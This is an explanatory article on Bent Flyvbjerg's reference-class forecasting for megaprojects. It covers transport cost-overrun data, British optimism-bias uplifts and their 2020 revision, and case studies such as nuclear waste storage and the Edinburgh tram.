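# Bent Flyvbjerg's method of reference-class forecasting for megaprojects

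## Why large projects overrun and what Flyvbjerg proposed

Reference-class forecasting predicts what a planned project will cost, how long it will take or how many people will use it. The forecaster works from the recorded outcomes of similar finished projects and mostly sets aside the details of the new plan. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar who taught at Aalborg University and later at Oxford, developed the method with colleagues in 2003 and 2004 for transport schemes. He mainly studies megaprojects, usually defined as infrastructure projects costing a billion dollars or more, such as metros, dams or airports. The underlying idea came earlier, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

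Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of finished projects similar to the planned one. It has to be large enough to support statistics and narrow enough that its members really are comparable.
2. Work out how outcomes are distributed in that class. For costs, this means finding what share of the projects overran by no more than 10%, no more than 20%, and so on up.
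3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The forecaster relies on the record of past projects instead of guessing which particular things will go wrong. Past tunnels, for example, show how often geological and safety problems occur and how much they have cost, even though nobody can say in advance which problem will hit a given tunnel.

Most planners forecast by studying the project itself, thinking through its unusual features and trying to foresee the events that will shape it. This is the inside view. The outside view starts from the outcomes of similar finished projects, and reference-class forecasting is a systematic way of taking it. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts by 2005, and none used reference-class forecasting.

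### How far the forecasts had missed

A cost overrun is the actual cost divided by the estimated cost, minus one, with both in constant prices to exclude inflation. If planners estimated £100 million and the project cost £145 million at the same price level, the overrun is 45%. The size of the overrun also depends on which estimate is used, because estimates change during a project. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) use the budget at the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved the project had good information. Someone judging a contractor would sensibly use the contract price instead, and would on average find a smaller overrun.

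In 2002, Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published the founding evidence, a study of costs in 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) presents those cost figures alongside a second set on traffic. Each error below is the actual figure minus the forecast, as a percentage of the forecast.

| What planners forecast | Projects | Average error | Standard deviation |
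|---|---|---|---|
| Rail construction cost | 58 | +44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridge and tunnel construction cost | 33 | +33.8% | 62.4 |
| Road construction cost | 167 | +20.4% | 29.9 |
| Rail passengers | 25 | −51.4% | 28.1 |
| Road vehicles | 183 | +9.5% | 44.3 |

Nine out of ten projects cost more than budgeted. The cost data span 70 years and the traffic data 30, and neither set shows forecasts improving. Rail projects did worst because they both cost more and carried fewer passengers than forecast. Flyvbjerg had cost and traffic figures for twelve urban rail projects, which averaged a 40.3% cost overrun and a 47.8% traffic shortfall. Those averages imply a construction cost per passenger roughly 2.7 times the forecast.

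A ranking by forecast can easily put a worse project first, because the size of the error varies from project to project. Some projects finish close to budget and others cost twice as much. The large standard deviations reflect how widely individual projects scatter around the average. If every estimate were too low by the same margin, the best project would still rank first.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues included every project for which they could get reliable data rather than drawing a random sample, and they concede that their sample probably does not represent transport projects as a whole. They think the true overruns are larger, partly because managers with a bad record have reason to withhold their figures. That is plausible, but they infer it from who is likely to release data and have not measured it. The bias could also run the other way, because notorious projects attract auditors,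 who leave records.

### Why Flyvbjerg blames bias

Bad forecasts are usually blamed on technical problems: poor data, crude models and inexperienced forecasters. If that were right, better data and models would fix the forecasts without a new method.

Flyvbjerg gives two arguments against explaining overruns as honest technical mistakes. First, such mistakes should make some estimates too high and others too low, with an average error near zero. Instead, planners on average underestimate costs and overestimate rail passengers by far too much for chance to explain. Second, forecasters should notice and correct technical mistakes over time, yet accuracy has not improved despite decades of heavy government spending on better data and models.

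The first argument applies to only four of the five distributions in the table. Flyvbjerg notes in his 2005 paper that those four have averages statistically different from zero, but that the fifth, road traffic, does look like ordinary technical error. Roads carried more traffic than forecast about as often as they carried less. The second argument assumes that professionals find out how their forecasts turned out. Where nobody checks, a technical fault could persist for a very long time.

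Flyvbjerg sees bias as the remaining explanation and distinguishes two kinds. Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect better outcomes than experience warrants. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate, with planners or promoters understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval. Averages alone do not distinguish the two, because both skew estimates in the same direction and could persist for decades. The abstract of the 2002 study, reprinted in Flyvbjerg's *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2013), attributes the underestimation to "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". By 2006, he considered optimism bias the main explanation where political pressure is low and strategic misrepresentation the main one where it is high. Critics dispute that bias is the main cause of overruns.

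Planners who are honestly too optimistic should welcome a better forecasting method, but it can do less about those who mislead on purpose. When cities compete for national rail funds, a city that submits a realistic estimate loses to one that does not. Flyvbjerg accepts that there is little demand for accuracy in such a contest, so he also wants independent reviews of forecasts and penalties for misleading ones.

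### The psychology, and the curriculum team

The theory that forecasters make honest mistakes goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that they published as a paper in 1979. They distinguish singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns the results of similar cases. For a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information includes how well novels generally sell. People rely on singular information and neglect distributional information, even when the singular information is scarce and unreliable.

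Planners tend to underestimate delays, an error known as the planning fallacy. A building finishes on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out, the weather holds, and so on. Each problem is unlikely, but there are many of them. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of delaying the work, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. People are bad at judging such combined probabilities by intuition. The margin they add for delays is rarely enough, because they start from the original estimate and adjust it too little.

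Kahneman and Tversky recommend an "external approach", later called the outside view, in which the forecaster asks how long similar projects usually take. They also suggest changing the unit of the estimate. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop starts adding up components, but is more likely to think of past overruns when asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget. Percentages also allow comparison between projects that otherwise have little in common, which Flyvbjerg's data would later rely on. Their report also contains a five-step procedure for correcting an expert's estimate, which they say nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

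Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's favourite illustration as the model for the method. Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Everyone wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. A member then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert replied, with some discomfort, that about 40% had never finished. Of the others, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team ignored all this and carried on. It finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

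The example contains all three steps in rough form. The reference class was the teams the expert could remember. For the distribution, 40% of those teams had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team's place in that distribution was "slightly below average". The expert already knew all of this when the team wrote down its first estimates, but nobody had thought to use it.

The story is weak evidence because it rests on one man's memory of one project. Flyvbjerg also describes an experiment in which new students predicted how they would do at college. On average they expected to beat 84% of their peers, which cannot be true of a whole group. A second set of students first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average self-rating was 20% lower. They were still overconfident, and predicting one's own grades is very different from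 estimating the cost of a railway.

The worst outcome in the curriculum story was giving up, which 40% of the teams did. A reference class based on cost overruns leaves out this outcome, because overruns are measured only for completed projects.

### From the 1979 paper to government policy

More than twenty years passed before anyone turned the idea into a routine for public works. *Megaprojects and Risk*, a 2003 book by Flyvbjerg, Nils Bruzelius and Werner Rothengatter, laid much of the groundwork. Much of the book concerns the Channel tunnel, the Great Belt link in Denmark and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden. Its closing chapter, *Beyond the megaprojects paradox*, reports that cost overruns of 50% to 100% in real terms are common in megaprojects, and that demand forecasts are commonly wrong by 20% to 70%.

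Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003), in *Four instruments of accountability*, blame institutions more than arithmetic. They argue that the main failing is the lack of any mechanism to measure whether a project meets its objectives, reward good performance and penalise bad. Wheeler (2004), in *Book Review*, summarises their four remedies. Promoters should open their information to public scrutiny and independent review. Governments should state what a project must achieve before anyone settles on a bridge or a tunnel, and should fix the economic rules in advance. Private investors should put up at least a third of the capital without a state guarantee, so that somebody with money to lose examines the forecasts. Wheeler liked the programme but doubted the independent experts, since whoever pays them will want to set the rules. He also asked whom readers should believe if the book tells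 them to trust neither cost estimates nor traffic forecasts.

Reference-class forecasting is one answer to that question, though the book does not seem to have proposed it. The closest it comes is the chapter *Dealing with risk*, where Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) complain that appraisers typically test a project against changes of 10% to 20% in costs or revenues, which is less than the average rail overrun. They want a probability distribution of possible outcomes instead. The second step of reference-class forecasting produces such a distribution, but their proposal does not include a rule for deriving one from a class of finished projects. The three steps most likely came after the book. In his own later history of the method, Flyvbjerg credits the theory to Kahneman and Tversky and to a 2003 article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, dates the practical method to 2003–2004,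 and names a 2005 article as the earlier publication that "briefly outlined" it. The book contributed the data, the diagnosis and the proposals on accountability.

In 2003 the British Treasury revised the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, and reported in the accompanying guidance a "demonstrated, systematic, tendency for project appraisers to be overly optimistic". It told appraisers to adjust their estimates using data from past projects, and indicated to departments that funding would depend on this. The Department for Transport then hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to collect the data and work out the adjustments, or uplifts, for different kinds of transport scheme. The department published their guidance in August 2004, and from then on local authorities seeking money for transport projects had to apply it. Flyvbjerg counts this as the first reference-class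 forecasting in practice, and dates the first recorded use on an actual project to that October, in a review of a planned Edinburgh tram line.

The American Planning Association, the main professional body for planners in the United States, endorsed the method in April 2005. It encouraged planners to use reference-class forecasting "in addition to traditional methods", especially for non-routine projects. The association had been much less receptive to the 2002 study. By Flyvbjerg's account, its staff planned an ambitious press campaign for the article, then dropped it because they feared the media would blame planners. The staff member concerned later told him instead that the article was newsworthy enough not to need a campaign. Flyvbjerg has remarked that the association found his remedy easier to embrace than his diagnosis, but he is a party to this dispute. The endorsement could not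 have rested on results, because the British guidance was only eight months old and no large project budgeted under it could have been finished.

The 2006 paper brought the theory, the three steps and the British figures together for project managers. Flyvbjerg's *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2012, in print 2013) extended the outside view to auditing other people's forecasts. He reports that Britain and Denmark had by then both made the method mandatory. He also quotes Kahneman as calling the recommendation to use distributional information the "single most important piece of advice" on making forecasts more accurate. This is hardly an independent endorsement, because the same words appear in Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper, where they describe the advice that Kahneman and Tversky gave in 1979.

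## Choosing the comparison projects and turning their overruns into uplifts

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), the guidance that Flyvbjerg and COWI wrote for the Department for Transport, shows the first two steps with real data. It normally calls for at least ten projects in a reference class. Finding enough projects conflicts with keeping them comparable. A class of all European transport projects would be large, but it would mix undersea tunnels with bus lanes. British metro extensions would resemble a planned British metro much more closely, but there are only a handful.

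Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles, describe a study of 52 projects in which matching projects on more properties made the forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because each class contained fewer projects. Some researchers instead weight past projects by their similarity to the new one, rather than including or excluding them. This reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. If ten close matches count fully and 90 looser ones count a tenth each, the 100 projects provide about as much statistical information as 33 equally weighted ones.

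Flyvbjerg chose three broad classes of project. He started from 353 projects with cost data, rejected 85 because the data were poor, and kept the 252 remaining projects that were in Europe and North America.

| Reference class | Projects | British | Foreign | p-value, British against foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 128 | 44 | 0.57 |
| Rail | 46 | 3 | 43 | 0.88 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 4 | 30 | 0.31 |

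Flyvbjerg divided the projects by type because, in earlier tests, overruns had differed widely between the three groups but only slightly within each. Metros and high-speed lines are therefore in the same class.

For some kinds of scheme, Flyvbjerg had too little data to run a test. He grouped light rail with other railways, and cycle paths and park-and-ride sites with roads, because he judged their scope and risks to be similar. He grouped guided buses with rail if they ran on tracks and with roads if they ran on rubber tyres. The Edinburgh tram, the first project on record to use the method, was a light rail scheme, so its uplift depended on his decision to group light rail with other railways. He took ranges for stations (4% to 51%) and IT systems (10% to 200%) from a 2002 review by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. He had no distributions behind those ranges, so he could not work out percentiles.

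### Pooling British and foreign projects

Only the roads class had many British projects. Flyvbjerg tested whether British and foreign overruns differed, then filled the other classes with foreign projects. The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups had the same overruns. A low value, conventionally below 0.05, is evidence of a difference. A high value could mean that the groups are alike or that the test had too few projects to tell them apart.

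Three British railways are too few to reliably detect anything but a very large difference from foreign ones. Rail overruns in the 2002 study had a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, so the difference between the average of three British projects and the average of 43 foreign ones has a standard error of 38 × √(1/3 + 1/43), or about 23 points. The difference must therefore reach roughly 45 points to count as significant. If British railways truly overran by 85% on average and foreign ones by 40%, the test would miss the difference about half the time. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 10 points for roads, so the road result is much better evidence that British and foreign projects were alike.

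Flyvbjerg concedes that the results for rail and for bridges and tunnels may be due to the small number of projects, and recommends repeating the tests with more British ones. He also argues that the same international contractors work in Britain and abroad, with similar risks and institutions. This argument is sensible, but it was an untested judgement about what causes overruns.

He also thinks the uplifts are too low. Bad results may go unreported, and managers who answered his questionnaires could often choose between several forecasts and several versions of the final cost. When he could not find the estimate made at the decision to build, he used the closest one available, usually a later estimate that may already have included some of the cost increase. He did not correct for any of this because nobody could measure the size of the problem, and a guess would have brought back the subjectivity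 he wanted to remove.

### The uplift formula

The second step starts by sorting the overruns in a class from smallest to largest. Let F(x) be the share of projects that overran by x or less. In the 2004 rail class, F(33%) is 0.4 and F(57%) is 0.8. If the funder accepts a probability r of exceeding the new budget, the uplift is

u = F<sup>−1</sup>(1 − r),

which is the (1 − r) quantile of F, or the smallest overrun that a share 1 − r of past projects stayed within.

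If the original estimate is B and the overrun is X, as a fraction of B, the project costs B(1 + X). An uplift of u raises the budget to B(1 + u), which the project exceeds only if X is greater than u. The probability of that is 1 − F(u), where F is the cumulative distribution of overruns in the reference class, and u is chosen so that this probability equals the accepted risk, r. The calculation treats X as a random draw from the reference class, so it assumes that the new project is as risky as the old ones and that its planners produced B in the same way. A funder who accepts a 20% risk of exceeding the budget on a railway needs the 80th percentile, or P80, which is an uplift of 57%.

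The table gives the 2004 uplifts beside those from a revision in 2020.

| Reference class | 2004 P50 | 2004 P80 | 2004 P90 | 2020 P50 | 2020 P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 45% | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 83% | 20% | 62% |

The higher percentiles depend on very few projects. Only about seven of the 34 bridges and tunnels overran by more than 55%, and three or four by more than 83%. The 55% uplift at P80 is therefore much less precise than it looks. Even if the 34 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true P80 would run from roughly 30% to more than 83%.

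### The 2020 revision

The department commissioned the revision from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose directors included Flyvbjerg. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) enlarged the classes to 977 roads, 355 railways and 117 bridges and tunnels, and added classes for delays and for shortfalls in use. The median railway took 20% longer than planned and carried 30% fewer passengers than forecast.

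The rail P50 fell by more than half while the P80 rose slightly, so the typical overrun was smaller but large overruns were about as large as before. The two editions treat contingency differently. In 2004 Flyvbjerg could not find out how much contingency the old budgets had contained, and told planners to add the uplift to a standard budget with its usual contingencies. In 2020 the consultants removed contingency from the old estimates and measured overruns from the base cost. For example, a project with a base cost of £100 million, a contingency of £10 million and a final cost of £132 million overran its full budget by 20% and its base cost by 32%. A planner who applies a 2020 uplift to an estimate that already includes contingency therefore allows for some risks twice.

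The rail P50 probably fell because the projects added since 2004 were of a different sort. They include 69 in Asia, for example, although the consultants found no significant difference in cost overruns between world regions. Removing contingency cannot explain the fall, because it makes overruns larger. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since half the railways in the 2020 class overran by 19% or less, whereas only 40% of those in the 2004 class overran by 33% or less, and a random sample of 46 would rarely differ that much.

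With more data, they also reversed one of the 2004 decisions on pooling. The difference between British and foreign roads was still not significant on their main test (p = 0.08), but it was on three others (p ≤ 0.001). They recommended a British class for road costs, which has a P80 of 37% instead of 47%. They kept the international classes for rail and for bridges and tunnels, because they consider any class under 20 projects too small and had only 18 British rail projects and six British bridges and tunnels. All six British bridges and tunnels had overrun, by 60% on average against 28% for the whole class, but with so few cases the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

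De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, reviewed the revision for the department. They found the analysis rigorous on the whole, though the data were confidential and they could not replicate it. They warned that large differences could look insignificant when groups are small, and asked the consultants to report the size of each difference as well as the p-value. They also pointed out that the main test checks for a general shift between two groups and assumes that both have the same spread. Two groups can therefore show no significant difference on the test and still have quite different P80s. The reviewers wanted better evidence that 20 to 30 projects are enough, and a check of the forecasts against projects left out of the classes.

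### The same median at every stage

British transport schemes need approval at three stages: the strategic outline business case, the outline business case, and the full business case, at which the government decides whether to build. The 2004 uplifts covered only the full business case, but the revision covers all three.

| Reference class | P50 at all three stages | P80, strategic outline | P80, outline | P80, full |
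|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 16% | 108% | 64% | 47% |
| Rail | 19% | 121% | 77% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 20% | 123% | 79% | 62% |

As plans become more detailed, the large overruns become smaller but the median overrun stays the same. Oxford Global Projects suggests three reasons for this. Many risks remain until construction is under way. Planners tend to adjust their first estimate only slightly. Major changes of scope affect only some projects, so they alter the worst outcomes but not the typical one.

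The P80 rises by 17 points from the full to the outline case, and by 61 points from the full to the strategic outline case, in all three classes and also for buildings and rolling stock. Five sets of projects measured separately would be unlikely to produce identical increases. It looks as though the consultants took the distributions for the full business case and applied a common adjustment to get the earlier ones. In that case the constant median is one finding, or one assumption, repeated across the classes. De Reyck and colleagues noticed something similar in the spreadsheet, where some values for roads at the two earlier stages agreed to 13 decimal places. They also doubted the constant median because their own data on British rail projects led them to expect a change between the strategic outline and outline stages.

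### Medians, means and the current uplifts

The reviewers objected mainly to the use of medians. Overruns are skewed because a project can go 200% over its estimate but cannot come in more than 100% under it. A few very large overruns raise the mean well above the median. In the 2020 rail class, the mean overrun is 30% and the median is 19%.

The difference between the P50 and the mean matters most to a government that pays for many projects. In 2004 Flyvbjerg advised such funders that they could use the P50, since savings on some projects would cover overruns on others. When overruns are skewed, the savings are too small to do this. A hundred railways estimated at £100 million each would have P50 budgets totalling £11.9 billion, but at the mean overrun they would cost £13 billion. A funder who wants a portfolio to stay within its total budget needs to budget using the mean. Oxford Global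 Projects recommended means for economic appraisal, but left out the highest and lowest 5% of overruns when calculating them. De Reyck and colleagues objected that extreme results are part of the risk.

The Department for Transport now bases its uplifts on mean overruns. Its *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) sets the rail uplift at 56% at the strategic outline stage, 33% at the outline stage and 30% at the full business case. The road uplifts, which come from the class of British projects, are 46%, 23% and 20%. For both rail and road, the first uplift is 26 percentage points higher than the last. This difference looks like a common adjustment, and it makes up more than half of the first road uplift.

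Before the revision, the Department for Transport asked for uplifts of only 4% on rail and 3% on roads at the full business case. Planners added those percentages to a figure that already included the average cost of the risks they had identified, whereas the new uplifts apply to the base cost. The new uplifts also have a narrower purpose than those of 2004. Planners use them to check whether a scheme's benefits would still justify its costs, but they set the budget's contingency from the project's own risk assessment. For a project that fits none of the classes, the department suggests building a special class.

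### A class for nuclear waste

A Swiss study shows how hard it can be to build a special reference class. Switzerland plans to bury its radioactive waste deep underground, and the operators of its nuclear plants pay into funds to cover the cost. The Swiss Energy Foundation had already called for raising the safety surcharge on the official estimate from 30% to 100% when Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018) estimated the risk of overruns in a study for the foundation, *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*.

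The researchers examined 87 waste stores and research sites but had cost overruns for only 22. Eleven were stores for high-level waste, with a median overrun of 40%, and eleven were stores for less radioactive waste, with a median of 73%. The researchers then considered adding 194 nuclear power plants, with a median overrun of 68%, and 31 underground mines. They found no statistically significant difference between either group of stores and the power plants (p = 0.89 and 0.64), so they pooled them into a class of 216. They left out the mines because, as a group, these had significantly smaller overruns than the nuclear projects.

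By the standard they used to include the power plants, the researchers could also have included the shallower mines. Neither group of stores differed significantly from those mines (p = 0.34 and 0.13), though both differed significantly from the deepest mines, whose median overrun was zero. With eleven stores in a group, the test will often miss substantial differences between types of project.

The final class has a P50 of 67% and a P80 of 202%. Power plants make up 90% of it, so the forecast mostly reflects overruns at nuclear power plants. Deciding whether a waste repository is more like a reactor or a mine depends on engineering as much as statistics, and the decision greatly affects the budget. With a base cost of about 8.2 billion Swiss francs, the P80 budget is roughly 25 billion.

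Budzier and colleagues also could not establish how much contingency the old estimates had included. The plant operators' cost study had allowed 23% for contingency. Of the past projects, 28% would have stayed within that allowance if the old estimates included no contingency, but only 3% if they included about 20%.

Sweden dealt with a similar shortage of precedents differently. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) recall in *Uniqueness Bias* that a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear plants and store the waste. Flyvbjerg said he could not help, because hardly any country had done it. But the official had noticed that consultants estimated a lower cost risk for this work than Flyvbjerg's data showed for ordinary roads and railways. That seemed absurd, since the work would take much longer and almost nobody had tried it. The official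 proposed using the transport figures as a minimum and revising them as evidence came in, and this became Swedish policy. Forecasters who use a class as a minimum need only believe that the new project is at least as risky as the old ones.

### Are megaprojects unique?

Planners often object that their project is unique and so has no reference class. Flyvbjerg replied in his 2013 paper on due diligence that railways differ in site and design but are alike in running over budget, and that "statistical similarity is all that is needed for statistical prediction". This is a good answer for a new railway, because many railways have overrun, but it is less useful for a new type of project, because nobody yet knows which past projects it will resemble.

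Flyvbjerg has since argued that the objection is itself a source of overruns. He and his colleagues define uniqueness bias as the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as more singular than they are. They asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with about five more percentage points of cost overrun. They found no significant link with delays or benefits, for which they had fewer data. They then looked for precedents for the 59 projects that scored seven or more, and found them for all 59 in the same organisation or industry.

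The managers gave their ratings after the projects had finished, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out statistically. High ratings also went with unknowns in the design and shifting requirements, so "unique" may partly have meant "difficult". The authors also conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated, but they cannot show this because they identified no project that was actually unique and so had nothing to correlate the ratings with. It is also unclear how far the result applies to railways or dams. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, compared 23 project types and found that IT projects carry a cost risk unlike the others.

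In *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors advise managers to assume that someone has already done a similar project and, if they cannot find one, to split theirs into components that do have precedents. The forecaster then has to combine the component forecasts. Mean costs can simply be added, but adding P80 budgets usually gives a total with more than an 80% chance of being enough, because the components rarely all go badly at once.

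Graham Winch, a British scholar of project management, has replied that megaprojects are relatively unique, meaning that a project may have only a few precedents, and these may differ from it in ways that affect the cost. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues accept that a project can be new to a place, as high-speed rail was to California. But they think California could have learned most of what it needed from the dozens of high-speed railways built elsewhere.

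The British road figures are some evidence for Winch's side. Once the consultants had enough roads to compare, most of their tests showed that British and foreign overruns were distributed differently. If location matters for something as standard as a road, it may well matter for megaprojects too, which are usually too few to test. Foreign precedents can still inform the forecast, but a P80 for a rare kind of megaproject is much less certain than one for a road.

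## Placing a new project in the distribution

In the third step, the forecaster decides where the new project belongs among the finished ones. By default, the uplift formula treats it as typical of its class. Planners tend instead to see their own estimate as the middle of the range of likely costs, although nine in ten transport projects have cost more than estimated. In the 2004 guidance, Flyvbjerg accepts this view only where planners have analysed and reduced the risks more thoroughly than their predecessors did.

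For a typical project, the calculation needs just one more decision: how much risk of exceeding the budget the client will accept.

### Choosing the level of risk

Flyvbjerg compared this choice to buying insurance in his evidence to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2018), a public inquiry into why the city's tram was late and over budget. More certainty costs more, and the cost rises steeply at the highest levels of certainty. The table applies the 2004 rail uplifts to a metro with an estimated cost of £300 million. The 95% uplift comes from *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018), and the others come from the guidance.

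| Chance of staying within budget | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £420 million |
| 60% | 45% | £435 million |
| 70% | 51% | £453 million |
| 80% | 57% | £471 million |
| 90% | 68% | £504 million |
| 95% | 80% | £540 million |

Raising the level of certainty from 50% to 60% costs £15 million, while raising it from 90% to 95% costs £36 million for half as much extra certainty. The estimate at 95% also depends on only the two or three worst of the 46 railways.

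Flyvbjerg recommends the P50 to funders with many projects, although the mean suits them better because overruns are skewed. A client with a single project and no further funds should choose the P80 or higher. The Department for Transport typically accepted a 20% risk of overrun on large local schemes. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that some owners of billion-pound projects want a P95, and that he had seen nobody go higher. An owner can also hold a P80 budget but give the project director a smaller one and the contractors a smaller one still, which makes the reserve harder to spend.

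The guidance gives two worked examples. A motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £115 million at P50 or £132 million at P80. A metro estimated at £300 million gets £420 million at P50 or £504 million at P80, but the last figure is an error. The P80 uplift of 57% gives £471 million, while £504 million matches the 68% uplift for P90. Flyvbjerg repeated the error in his 2006 paper. A client who used the printed figure would have set aside £33 million more than P80 required.

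### When to depart from the default

Flyvbjerg conceded in 2004 that placing a project by judgement is itself "liable to optimism bias", so he set strict conditions for using a smaller uplift. Planners need evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the planners of past projects did. If the evidence suggests they estimate worse, they should use a larger uplift. A promise of better risk management is not enough, because estimates had been too low for 70 years without improving.

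Flyvbjerg makes an exception for planners whose budgets already include the results of a detailed risk analysis, since a full uplift would count some risks twice. He suggests checking such claims against unit costs. If the budget for a planned road includes these allowances, it should be higher per mile than the budgets for similar roads without them.

At the inquiry, counsel asked Flyvbjerg why he let planners claim that their project was less risky than its class. He answered that it would be a mistake to apply the class average to a team that had delivered ten projects in a row on budget, but that he had never come across such a team. Whenever he asked clients whether they were better or worse than the reference class, they said neither, which he attributes to the same organisations using the same methods. In his practice, then, the third step usually means reading a figure off the distribution,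 and nearly all the judgement is used in choosing the class.

When a scheme combines different types of work, the forecaster applies a separate uplift to each part and adds up the results. At P80, an £80 million road with a £20 million bridge needs £105.6 million plus £31 million, or about £137 million. Flyvbjerg warns that forecasters can reintroduce optimism when they choose how to divide a project.

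In 2004, planners had to choose larger uplifts by judgement for estimates made before the decision to build, because there were no good data. After approval, Flyvbjerg's simple rule reduces the uplift in proportion to spending, so when 40% of the budget has been spent, 60% of the uplift remains. For the £300 million metro at P80, that leaves an uplift of 34% and a budget of £403 million.

This is the same as assuming that the first £120 million of work cost what the planners expected, then adding the full 57% to the remaining £180 million. The rule works well if the risks are spread evenly over the spending. A metro that has finished its tunnels probably has less risk left than the rule implies, and one that has bought only land and trains probably has more.

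### The five-step version

Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 article gives the forecaster's judgement a larger role. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, apply the same five steps to infrastructure. The forecaster chooses a class and works out its distribution, as in Flyvbjerg's version, and then makes an intuitive estimate of where the new project will fall. The fourth step is to judge how reliable such estimates are, and the fifth is to pull the estimate towards the class average:

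corrected estimate = m + r(e − m)

The corrected estimate is m + r × (e − m), where m is the average outcome in the class, e is the intuitive estimate, and r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, from 0 to 1. Ideally r comes from the forecaster's own record. Suppose that railways in the class cost $7 billion on average, the forecaster's intuitive estimate is $4 billion, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is then 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. It would be $7 billion if r were 0 and $4 billion if r were 1.

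The formula can fail to correct forecasts that are consistently too low. If a forecaster always predicts exactly half the final cost, the correlation is 1, because correlation measures only how closely forecasts and outcomes move together. The formula therefore leaves the $4 billion estimate unchanged, even though the railway will cost $8 billion. The five steps remove this bias only if the forecaster allows for it when making the intuitive estimate.

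Flyvbjerg's three steps correct the bias directly, because the uplift comes from the gap between past estimates and past costs. They also don't require a value for r, which few organisations have the records to calculate, and they provide a budget for any level of risk. But they use nothing the planners know about the project except its estimated cost, so a careful estimate gets the same percentage added as a careless one. They also don't remove the inside view completely, because doubling the estimate still doubles the budget.

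### The Edinburgh tram

In October 2004 the engineering consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism bias, for a total of about £320 million. Flyvbjerg recounts that Arup applied the new rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. At most 40% of the railways in the class had stayed within a 25% overrun, so the promoter's budget would probably be too small.

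Arup considered its own figures low because Line 2 had not even reached the outline business case, while the uplifts were for projects at the decision to build. It also found no advanced risk analysis that would justify smaller uplifts. Another reason to think the figures low is that Arup left out the usual contingencies, which the 2004 guidance told planners to include before adding the uplift. A 10% contingency, once the norm for British highways, would have raised the figures to about £393 million and £440 million.

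Flyvbjerg and colleagues present a 2007 re-evaluation of the tram as a reaction to this forecast. The connection is doubtful because the re-evaluation came more than two and a half years after Arup's review and under a new government.

Nobody can check Arup's figures against the outcome, because the city never built Line 2 as planned. The promoter combined parts of Lines 1 and 2 into a new scheme, whose first phase would run from the airport to Newhaven on the coast. Its budget was £498 million in the final business case of December 2007 and £512 million by the end of contract negotiations in 2008. The line that opened in 2014 stopped in the city centre, well short of Newhaven, and reportedly cost £776 million.

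Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% in real terms. However, £776 million is also 52% more than £512 million, so their figure may include inflation. It also seems to make no allowance for the missing stretch of line. If their figure is correct, the overrun is well above the 2004 P50 uplift for rail and just below the P80. In a later class of 63 light-rail projects, the median overrun was 25%, and 23% of projects did worse than Edinburgh. Edinburgh's result is compatible with the distribution, but a single project cannot confirm it.

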